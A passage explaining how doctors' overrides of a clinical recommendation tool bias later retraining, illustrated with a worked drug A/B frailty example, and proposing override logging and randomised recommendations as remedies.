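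A blinded review, like the one suggested earlier for accepted insulin doses, could show which overrides were justified. It should cover both accepted and refused advice, because a review of overrides alone would miss any wrong advice that doctors accepted. Simply comparing patient outcomes after accepted and refused advice would be misleading, since doctors often refuse advice for unusual or very ill patients.

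### Updating a rule with data it has changed

The same selection can distort the next version of the rule. Suppose drugs A and B work equally well in a group of 1,000 patients. The 100 who are frail have a 40% chance of a good outcome with either drug, and the other 900 have an 80% chance. The tool recommends A for everyone and has no record of frailty. Doctors follow it except for 50 of the frail patients and 10 of the others, who get B.

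| Drug | Frail patients | Other patients | Expected good outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 890 | 732 of 940 (78%) |
| B | 50 | 10 | 28 of 60 (47%) |

An algorithm trained on these records would estimate that A is 31 percentage points better. The updated tool would recommend A more strongly, and doctors might give B to even fewer patients. The data would seem to confirm the tool's advice even though the drugs are equally good. Even without this confounding, widespread use of A would leave too few patients on B for a reliable comparison. Zhao describes a similar cycle in the allocation of care, where giving a group fewer resources can reduce its observed benefit and appear to justify giving it even less.

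Developers can reduce the problem by recording why doctors override the tool and adding missing facts, such as frailty, to the model. This helps only with reasons that doctors state and that can be recorded. A stronger safeguard is to randomise the tool's recommendation when two treatments are nearly tied. Analysts can then compare patients according to which treatment the tool recommended, whatever their doctors prescribed. Randomisation makes the two groups comparable and keeps both treatments in the data. This would be a trial within routine care, so it would need ethical approval and appropriate consent, and doctors would have to remain free to choose either treatment.
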